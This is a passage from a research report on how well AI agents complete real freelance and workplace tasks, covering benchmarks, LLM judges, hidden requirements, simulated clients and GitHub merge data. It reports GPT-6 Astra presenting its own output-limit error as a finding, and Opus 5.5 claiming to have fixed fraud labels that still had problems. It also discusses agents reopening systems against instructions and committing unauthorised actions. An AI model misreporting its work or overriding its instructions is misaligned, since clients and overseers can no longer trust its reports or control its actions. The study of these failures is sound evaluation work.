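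The models, scaffolds, budgets and critic all changed together, so the rise from 2.5% can't be divided neatly among them. Running a launch model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the mid-2026 set-up would give a good estimate of how much the set-up contributed. The published comparisons offer only partial evidence. At launch, GPT-5 completed four projects with a command-line scaffold and two with a scaffold that operated a desktop, which suggests the scaffold could matter, but the numbers are tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2% in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and Opus 4.8 scored twice that in the new set-up, but both the model and the set-up had changed.

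The clearest evidence that models improved comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5. Both worked in Claude Code with a critic, and Fable 5 completed 38 projects, while Opus 4.8 completed 20. Most of this difference is probably due to the model, even though Fable 5 had three times the budget. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more per token, the unit of text that developers bill for, and set both limits so that most projects would finish before reaching them.

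The same reasoning also applies to the November results, though with less certainty. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is nearly double the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same table. Comparing models within that table is probably safer than comparing 41.3% with the 15.8% from mid-2026, when budgets and tools may have been different.

Larger budgets can also reduce the net value of a success, so a higher automation rate doesn't always make the agent a better deal. When an attempt at a $200 job costs $2, the main expense is checking the result. If an agent used the full $150, the break-even rule would require the client to accept three attempts in four, even if checking cost nothing. This example is unfavourable to the agent, since most attempts stop short of the limit and many projects cost far more than $200.

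### An LLM judge that accepted too much

Because human grading is slow, the Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge to replace it. The judge opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the work from four earlier models. The Center for AI Safety adjusted a single threshold until the judge's overall acceptance rate for those models matched the human rate, then applied the judge to two newer models.

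| Model | Human evaluators | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times the 15 that people accepted. Even if its acceptances had included all 15, about two-thirds of them would have been wrong. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. As with K-Bench's judges, its rankings were more dependable than its pass rates.

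Matching people's overall acceptance rate was a weak test of an automated judge, because a judge can accept 3% of the work, as people do, but not the same deliverables. The error then grows when newer models produce more work that looks finished.

In one architecture project, for example, the brief asked for photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan and site photographs. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the image was supposed to show was a malformed shape with no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the model in 3D software and look at its geometry. The Center for AI Safety argues that current agents are weakest at that kind of computer use, so an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades.

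The critic agent may have the same weakness. If it can't detect that an image and a model don't match, it will approve the work too early and the first agent will stop revising. That would help explain why agents with a critic still submitted so much unacceptable work, although nobody has published a comparison of the critic's approvals with the evaluators' verdicts.

A forecaster who relied on the judge's scores would have concluded that the acceptance rate rose from 3% to 18% or 19% between these generations of models, when it actually rose to 6% or 8%. Recalibrating the judge on each new generation would avoid some of this overestimate, but it would require the human grading that the judge was meant to replace.

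### How much can the verdicts bear?

Mazeika and colleagues report that their human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the verdicts are reliable, because the evaluators rejected almost everything. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

A more useful figure would be how often a second evaluator accepts work that the first has accepted. If the 94.4% refers to pairs of accept-or-reject verdicts, that figure depends heavily on how much each evaluator accepts. If each accepts 3% of the work, the second would accept only about 7% of what the first accepted, compared with 44% if each accepts 5%. So the 94.4% is compatible both with evaluators who hardly agree at all on what counts as acceptable and with evaluators who agree fairly often.

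Mazeika and colleagues also checked every acceptance by hand, which should have removed most of the undeserved ones. To look for undeserved rejections, two of them graded one AI deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no errors. Finding none in 50 still allows a true error rate of up to 5.8%, as they point out. An error rate that high would have put Manus at about 8% instead of 2.5%, but the launch agents would still have failed at most of the work.

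These checks become more informative at higher scores, but also harder to do. If evaluators accept 41.3% of the work, two of them choosing at random would agree only 52% of the time, so 94% agreement would be far above chance. But auditing every acceptance would mean checking about 99 projects for one model instead of six. The faults are also harder to find. In eleven minutes an evaluator can notice that a video is eight seconds long, but may miss one wrong dimension in a set of floor plans. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

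Missed faults would make the recent scores too high. Other features of the design probably make them too low.

The human deliverable is the reference, so it passes by definition. The index didn't include a second freelancer's work, so we don't know how often evaluators would reject another competent professional's version of the same job. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. If evaluators here would accept 70% of second freelancers' work, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be 59% of the human rate. The same adjustment would have raised Manus from 2.5% to only 3.6%, so the missing baseline matters much more now that scores are higher.

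Evaluators also know which deliverable is the AI's, because the other one is labelled as the reference. Their training covered common AI failures, such as nonsensical text in images. This helps them find real faults, but it could also make them harsher on AI work than on human work with the same flaws. Mixing in some freelancers' work without labels would test for this and also supply the baseline.

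The evaluators aren't the people paying, and after studying the freelancer's version they may reject somewhat worse work that a client would have accepted. Agents also couldn't ask questions or respond to a client's complaints. The critic lets an agent revise, but it has access only to the brief and the files, whereas a client could say which kind of prong the ring should have. More than a third of the launch deliverables were incomplete, and over a sixth had corrupted files. When a file won't open, a client normally asks for it again.

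The choice of projects affects the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, which lowers the score compared with the whole freelance market. They also left out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on contact with people, which probably raises it. So 41.3% is best read as a result for self-contained digital projects, mainly creative and technical ones, and not as the share of remote work that an agent could take over.

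None of these objections explains the trend. Evaluators may be consistently too strict or too lenient, but that would not raise the number of acceptable projects from six to 99. The objections matter more for the absolute acceptance rate, since a real client could plausibly accept noticeably more or less than 41.3% of Fable 5.2's work.

### A researcher tries to hand over the job

An organisation that tests agents on its own work does not have to guess what a client would accept. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, picked three tasks from the organisation's recent work, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it, and judged whether the result was good enough to use. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that all three attempts failed, and gives Ho's forecasts for when agents would succeed.

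| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Too many small errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Part of the text copied, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

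The economic model has more than forty parameters, and its equations are difficult to solve reliably. Claude Code read the paper and quickly built a site with working graphs, but the site's forecasts of economic growth were far from those of the original. Ho could see that at once because Epoch had published the original. An outside evaluator with 20 minutes and no correct version to compare it with might well have missed the error.

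Claude Opus 4.5 got two rounds of feedback on the article, because colleagues comment on Ho's own drafts. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions it was meant to cover. Ho wrote about forty comments of a sentence or two each. Claude added the graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and the text still had inaccuracies and unexplained terms. Ho decided it would be easier to start again, so in this case neither the first draft nor the chance to revise it saved the client much work.

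Moving an article between websites takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying. Claude's browser extension had trouble selecting the text of a Google document. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to the newsletter site but made up the footnotes. Its cursor also hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. An evaluator who graded only the finished files would miss that risk.

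Ho alone wrote the prompts, judged the results and chose the tasks, deliberately picking ones that agents would find hard. Ho also says a more skilled user might have got better results. The trial is therefore better evidence of what an acceptable result requires than of how often agents produce one.

### Epoch as the employer

In October 2026 Epoch repeated the idea on a larger scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

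Epoch graded the results with rubrics and would hand over a task only if the score was 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, at 65%.

Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from this that agents are 65% of the way to automation, because the agents may have met the easier criteria. They could propose promising research directions, for example, but had more trouble turning one into an experiment that someone could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A research organisation couldn't publish a report like that, even if it were complete, well written and correctly formatted.

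In another task, agents received many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to make a new one. Fable 5.1 put so much information in its chart that the main point was hard to see, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The agents generally did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks like this, where they had to infer a standard from examples. Open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined work.

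In November, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, would not have predicted that gap, because the two models are roughly tied on it. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which fits the Center for AI Safety's experience with agents that judge themselves.

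Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as Epoch would expect from a contractor, though not from an employee. So even one small organisation may have no single threshold for "professional quality", and the same work can be acceptable or not depending on the role it is supposed to fill. Perhaps an organisation expects to check a contractor's work and fit it into a larger project, but expects an employee to have done that already.

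Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects but none of Epoch's tasks to the employee standard. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, since an agent with a 41.3% chance on each of 11 independent tasks would fail all of them about three times in a thousand. The differences in tasks and standards are more likely causes. The index compares an agent's work with one freelancer's in a review of about ten minutes, on a job that needs no knowledge of the client beyond the brief. Epoch's staff know their own subject and style, would have to put their names to the result, and require every item on the rubric. Because a deliverable can meet most criteria and still fail a critical one, an average of 82% is compatible with at least one serious failure in every deliverable.

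Epoch's selection of tasks also contributes to the zero. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. This is the one clear case in either test where the people who needed the work accepted and used it. If a test drops every task that agents master, the remaining tasks will always make agents look incapable. A measure of progress should therefore include the number of tasks dropped as well as the average score on those that remain.

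The test is also small. Even if agents succeeded at one in five tasks of this kind, they would fail all 11 tasks in a random set about 9% of the time. The tasks come from a single employer whose work is mostly research and communication about AI, so a company that needs routine spreadsheets might find the agents' work acceptable far more often.

Epoch's results also lack a human baseline. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every October deliverable if a person had submitted it. But rejection and revision are very different outcomes, and most people's first drafts need some revision. A capable new hire with the same files, one attempt and nobody to ask might also have scored below 100%.

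## Experiments with unstated requirements and with revision

Most tests of agents don't let them ask questions or revise their work after comments, as a new employee could when making a chart. A failure could therefore mean that the agent lacked the skill or that nobody had told it what the client wanted. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations in several experiments, most of them from 2026, by varying what the agent knows, whether it can ask questions, and whether it gets a second attempt.

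### Four kinds of hidden requirement

Every brief is an incomplete contract, but the gaps differ in how a worker could fill them.

| Hidden requirement | Example from the shop's workbook | How a worker could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional convention | The chart's axes have labels | Know the trade |
| Fact in the client's files or systems | The layout matches May's file, which is in the shared folder | Look for it |
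| Preference the client would state if asked | Refunds count in the month of the refund, not of the sale | Ask |
| Misdescribed need | The owner really wants to know why bank deposits are low, which a sales workbook won't explain | Question the brief |

The boundaries depend on the job. If the shop had kept no copy of May's file, the layout would be a preference that only the owner or the accountant could state.

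Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, instead sort missing information by its content: the goal, the constraints, the inputs, and context such as jargon or business rules. They based these categories on the ways agents failed at 33 simulated office tasks. The scheme suits experimenters who want to delete information from a brief, but it doesn't record where an agent could have found that information, which we need to know to judge whether the agent should have done better. For example, the scheme classifies a request to list the "top customers" as missing a constraint, whether the definition is in last year's report or only in the sales director's head.

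### Why benchmarks leave them out

Fair grading seems to require that the agent could have known what the grader checks. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule for a system that generates command-line tasks for training agents. Without such a rule, training would penalize agents for failing to guess unstated requirements. The system keeps a task only if the reference solution passes the private tests and the instructions state every tested requirement that the agent can't infer from the files in its workspace.

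This discoverability rule allows professional conventions and facts in the client's files if the agent can infer them. It excludes preferences known only to the client, because the agent has nobody to ask. It also excludes needs the client misdescribed, because the instructions define the goal. Some benchmarks of freelance work are stricter. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had freelancers screen past Upwork jobs for briefs that needed no substantial follow-up questions.

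Experimenters can put preferences and misdescribed needs back without abandoning the rule, by giving the agent somebody to ask.

### Letting agents ask

Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could already do and had a language model delete one or two pieces of information from each. On tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on every original at least once in three attempts. With two pieces missing, it succeeded on 38.7% of them, rising to 80.6% when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 dropped to 40.3% and recovered to 77.4%. Random omissions would probably lower success rates less, because half of the altered tasks were ones that agents had failed in every trial after the deletions.

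Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption when given a phrase such as "the file", but they sometimes asked when the detail was missing entirely.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* from larger commissions, Upwork software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files. It can question a simulated client for any number of rounds, then writes the software without further contact. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, using the full requirements, and a second copy checks each reply before the agent sees it. The agent succeeds only if its software passes every acceptance test. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%.

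Li and colleagues also ran two cheaper models without any questions and with the full requirements from the start.

| Agent | No questions | Questions before coding | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions recovered 62% of the difference in score between no questions and full requirements for Luna, and 52% for GLM. The scores without questions probably understate client acceptance. The tests rely on a specific start command and output format, and the agent learns some of these details only from the client, so a program the client would have liked could fail because it used a different command. The original jobs also had at least eight milestones and 20 messages each, so questions may matter more here than on ordinary jobs.

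Agents stopped asking questions surprisingly early, typically with full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Yet their software met 78% to 89% of all requirements, so they must have inferred or guessed many of the rest. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the requirements but passed only 67% of the tasks, because each task has about five requirements and missing any one of them fails the task.

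A freelancer would normally keep asking questions while working. When Li and colleagues let agents do this, Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM's from 39% to 13%. They suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. If so, contact with the client helps only agents that can revise their plans cleanly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that benchmarks of long tasks seldom vary when the agent may ask, so there is little other evidence on this. In the real conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed on average 69% of their later requirements in the first quarter of the recorded period, so asking early would uncover most of them but not all.

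### When the client asks for the wrong thing

*FDE-Gym* includes tasks in which the client has misdescribed what it needs. Its name comes from forward-deployed engineers, whom software vendors place inside a customer's organisation. Industry experts turned 20 real projects into simulated companies with documents, a working system and staff who follow scripts. They then changed key facts to make 95 tasks. In some tasks, the person who commissions the work is right about the problem, so an agent can't do well by always distrusting the request.

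In one scenario, a vice president at a well-drilling company wants a success story about generative AI for the November board meeting. The vice president asks for a daily summary email and a chat box called "Ask your wells", and adds that the system for classifying downtime is already in place and outside the project. An agent could deliver the email and the chat box on time, pass every functional check, and still make no difference to the business.

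The company's real problem is the monthly credit it claims for downtime its contractor causes. The existing script classifies downtime by keywords and wrongly charges some hours to the contractor. Each month the contractor disputes at least one line, which suspends that month's credit. To fix this, the agent has to change the system that the vice president excluded. The agent must find the rule in the contract, confirm its reading with the cost engineer, and get approval from someone who is away that week. The grader then runs the new system on 90 drilling reports and measures the hours it correctly charges to the contractor.

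Every scenario has a business measure like this one, and the score is

score = (agent's result − result with no change) / (reference result − result with no change) − cost of contacts

An agent that matches the experts' reference solution without contacting anyone scores 1. An unauthorised action or similar incident cancels any improvement. An agent that does exactly what the sponsor asked scores at most 0.2, unless the request was correct and complete.

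Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score in October 2026, 0.56. It resolved 14 of the 95 tasks, meaning it scored at least 0.8 on each without an incident. The benchmark's makers also varied how much the instructions revealed for the 20 original tasks.

| What the instructions contain | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem, the rules and the scoring | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
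| The problem only | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| A vague request | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| The sponsor's original request | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Leaving out the rules lowered these three models' scores by 0.28 on average, and using the sponsor's request lowered them by only another 0.04, though with so few tasks that second drop could be as large as 0.14. The makers had expected misleading requests to do the most damage. A plausible explanation is that agents that look for the rules also find the real problem, because other staff and documents contradict the sponsor. Agents do worse when nothing contradicts a mistaken request. *FDE-Gym* cites score drops of up to 46.7% on XYEval, a benchmark whose users ask about a wrong solution instead of their real problem.

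Some of the 0.28 drop comes from deductions for asking questions rather than from worse systems. These deductions rose from 0.07–0.10 to 0.18–0.24 across the three models, which explains roughly 30% to 60% of the drop. Experts set the size of the deductions, and nobody told the agents that questions would lower their scores. Before the deductions, Opus 5.5's systems scored at least 0.8 on 40 tasks. A client who doesn't mind answering ten or twelve questions would therefore be much happier with the agent than its total of 14 resolved tasks suggests.

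Weak agents often left the customer worse off. The systems that Mistral Small 4 delivered did so on 51 of the 95 tasks, even before counting contact costs. For work like this, a failed attempt can cost much more than the price of the attempt and the review.

### Hazards that nobody mentioned

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on professional conventions and on facts buried in the client's code. Senior engineers wrote 60 tasks, most of them in companies' private code, with requests as short as "Make this faster". The agent can't get questions answered while it works, and it never sees the 1,287 grading criteria. A quarter of the criteria check that it avoided a plausible mistake. It passes a task only if it meets every criterion in the top two grades of severity, about six per task. Of these, 54% concern something other than whether the code works, much like the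 maintainers' objections to patches that worked but were poorly written.

In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in the settings for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers. The fix is trivial, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, which spreads traffic across the servers. The rubric covers whether the agent noticed this and warned the user before anything went live.

Doing too much can also be a mistake. A user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations, which the app could already do. Claude Opus 5.5 found the existing code but built a second system, which passed 267 tests. A good engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user needed.

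An agent can also fail by claiming to have fixed more than it did. Opus 5.5 repaired more of a faulty set of fraud labels than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but its attempt failed because it reported that it had fixed the labelling while known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added, and what it couldn't fix without the data.

Three Claude models had the highest pass rates in November 2026: Fable 5.2 (52.2%), Sonnet 5.5 (50.6%) and Opus 5.5 (46.1%). GPT-6 Astra's rate was 31.1%, and 13 of the 19 models were below 19%. Progress is fast, since Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of only 32.2%. But the engineers built every task around a point where a leading model had failed, so the pass rate on a company's ordinary requests is likely to be much higher.

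### A second attempt with feedback

Yi and colleagues tested revision on 322 past Upwork jobs, all fairly simple and fixed-price. Freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job. An agent passed a job if it met every criterion marked critical or important. If it failed, a freelancer commented on each criterion and the agent could try again.

| Agent (November 2025) | Completed at first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs rescued |
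|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

After one round of expert feedback, agents succeeded on about a fifth of the failed jobs they retried. The feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because Yi and colleagues didn't give agents a second attempt without it. In *APEX-Agents*, simply repeating a task produced some successes. The feedback was also more systematic than most clients', since it covered each criterion separately.

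According to the published procedure, the agents had the rubric from the start, so the freelancers' comments mostly pointed out mistakes rather than supplying hidden requirements. The agents had simple scaffolds and no web access, and newer agents might use comments better. Yi and colleagues warn that their rubrics leave out taste and polish, so a completed job isn't necessarily one the client would have accepted.

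Feedback can also create hidden requirements. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) gives agents design briefs followed by several rounds of scripted comments. One brief required packaging for five products once the client had chosen a direction. The client then chose a direction and asked for a different shade of lime. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, changed the shade on its sample of two products, while Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, delivered all five. Codex may have lost track of the brief, but agents also had instructions to make only the requested change, so it is hard to blame Codex for not delivering all five.

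Some comments made no sense. In another job, the client told the agents to keep the second version of a gift box, but neither agent had made a second version, so both asked for clarification. An automatic checker that looked only for the revised files would have counted this as a failure, although asking was probably right.

### Missing information or missing skill?

The agents' results with full information let us estimate roughly how much of the shortfall came from missing information. On SWE-Clar, Luna failed 51% of tasks when it could ask questions and 25% when it had the full requirements, so about half of its failures came from missing information. The same calculation works for FDE-Gym if we treat the reference solution's score of 1 as the target and measure the shortfall in hundredths of a point.

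| Agent and benchmark | Shortfall when the agent has to ask | Removed by full information | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-Clar | 51 | 26 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, SWE-Clar | 61 | 32 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, FDE-Gym | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, FDE-Gym | 54 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, FDE-Gym | 67 | 40 | 27 |

Full information removes between 51% and 60% of the shortfall in every row. The benchmarks are very different, so this close agreement is partly luck, and both use jobs that leave a lot of information to find. Missing information should explain much less of the shortfall in self-contained work like the Remote Labor Index projects, where the brief is supposed to contain everything.

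"Missing information" is also a generous description, because the agents in the table could have asked for more, and knowing what to ask is part of a freelancer's skill. A client could still close this half of the gap by writing a better brief, without waiting for a better model, but the other half would remain. On FDE-Gym, Opus 5.5 obtained every key fact from the staff in 23 tasks, but its system reached 0.8 in only 10 of them, even before contact costs were deducted. UpBench's results with older models are similar. Agents given complete briefs, the rubric and a round of expert comments still failed between 49% and 68% of the jobs.

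### Do simulated clients behave like real ones?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents with simulated customers. They had 451 people play the customers instead, and compared their behaviour with that of 31 language models in the same roles. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The models were too polite and cooperative, and gave complete information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers quietly changed course instead of objecting. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

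Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending only on the simulator used. Simulation also underestimated success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where GPT-4o had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance explains some of this, because the researchers sorted 18 tasks by only five simulated runs each. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that testing with a single simulated customer would hide.

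The people in both studies were paid to play a customer, so real clients with their own money at stake could differ further.

SWE-Clar's simulated client is probably too reliable, since human clients misremember things and change their minds. The checking model sent back 561 of 4,418 draft replies, and about 300 of those were wrong. Without the check, at least 7% of the answers would have misled the agent. But a real client might also volunteer something useful, whereas the simulated one mostly answers what the agent asks. FDE-Gym avoids differences between simulators by scripting what each staff member knows and when they will reveal it. The scripts include limited patience and mistaken beliefs, which makes the staff less helpful than most simulated users but also less flexible than people.

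### Is it fair to grade unstated criteria?

Clients reject work for reasons that weren't in the brief, so a benchmark that predicts acceptance must also fail work for such reasons. An agent could then fail because it didn't guess one expert's opinion. Heiner and colleagues reduce this risk by judging the outcome rather than the method. Their sample criterion is for a task in which the user wants the server to report success to partners even when it has failed to process their messages, so that the partners stop resending them. The agent can meet the criterion by preventing the loss of messages by any method, or by following the request and warning the user about the loss.

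Professionals still have to agree on whether the agent met the criterion. In a small study of similar tasks, two engineers agreed on 85% of verdicts. At that rate, if disagreements were independent across criteria, they would agree on all six must-pass criteria only about 38% of the time. They would agree on the overall result more often, since both could fail the same attempt for different reasons. But the 85% may be too high, because the engineers saw the verdict of three AI graders whenever it was unanimous.

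The grading rules can affect a score more than the quality of the work does. When Pan and Wang had a model regrade two written reports using a rubric designed for reports, the reports' scores rose from 16 and 68 out of 100 to 100 each.

A human baseline would show whether competent professionals meet the hidden criteria. *sudo L7* doesn't report one, and FDE-Gym's makers are still collecting theirs. Without one, a low score could mean that agents lack judgement or that the criteria require more than most engineers would deliver.

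Grading an agent on a client's preferences is fair only if the agent can ask about them. A different problem arises when clients misdescribe their needs, because work that helps them may not satisfy them. The drilling company's vice president wanted something to show the board, and might gladly have accepted the email and the chat box. FDE-Gym would give that work at most 0.2. An agent that reopened the downtime system against instructions would score far higher, but the client might have been less willing to accept its work.

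## What happens to AI work in real use

Most of the clients described so far were simulated, or were evaluators imagining what a client would do. In ordinary use, people choose which jobs to give an agent, correct its work and deal with the consequences. Records of real use usually show more acceptance than one-attempt tests do, but some of the difference is due to users' choices and corrections.

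### Merge rates on GitHub

Software again offers the most evidence, because anyone can see whether a public project merged a pull request. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot. The study appeared in February 2026, so it mostly covers agents from 2025.

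Codex has a large effect on the average merge rate. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21,799 of the pull requests came from Codex. Without them, the merge rate would be about 51%. Codex's high rate may partly reflect how developers use it. The median time to a decision on its pull requests was within an hour, compared with 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. A developer who reads the code before opening a pull request has already thrown out the worst attempts and can merge the rest at once.

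Acceptance also depends on the kind of work. Projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes and 79% of their changes to continuous integration, but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to improve performance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a similar advantage for structured, routine changes, though the advantage shrank as projects matured.

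On average, projects merge people's pull requests somewhat more often than agents'. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people, excluding pull requests still open. The two groups did different work, with agents writing more documentation and tests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a closer comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, in which projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than those the same developers wrote themselves.

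Agents' pull requests can have a higher overall merge rate than human ones even when they are less likely to be merged within the same project. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed files telling automated tools how to set up servers, networks and permissions. Some developers had submitted an agent's work under their own accounts, and only traces in the code's history revealed the agent. Projects merged 87.4% of these "silent" pull requests and 78.9% of human ones. But within the same project, and after adjusting for size, date and tool, the silent pull requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones. The most likely explanation is that developers used agents more in projects that merge nearly everything.

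Whether a pull request was merged or rejected doesn't clearly show what anyone thought of the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites earlier findings that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent, and that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, contributors with little ownership of a project's code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members.

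### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company's internal records can show what happens to the rest of the development process when agents write most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

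The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed in the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, so the full doubling probably includes the effect of other changes at the company. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

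The available signs of quality held up fairly well. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones.

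Meanwhile, people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Since the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, the number that no person reviewed must have grown about ninefold. With less human review, a steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality than the same rate was in 2024.

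The count of undone changes has a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

The company was also a favourable place for AI. It set no limits on spending, and by April 2026 its developers were using an average of $856 of Claude Code a month, or roughly $19 per pull request. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. METR's maintainers, who turned down much of the code that had passed the tests, were also working on large, long-established projects.

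### More code, fewer releases

A merged change is only part of a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many developers in the same year may have been using AI privately.

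With all three generations of tools, commits (saved sets of changes) rose 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on rose 50%, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose 30%. The effect shrinks at almost every step between writing code and releasing it.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Model's prediction for autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
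| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

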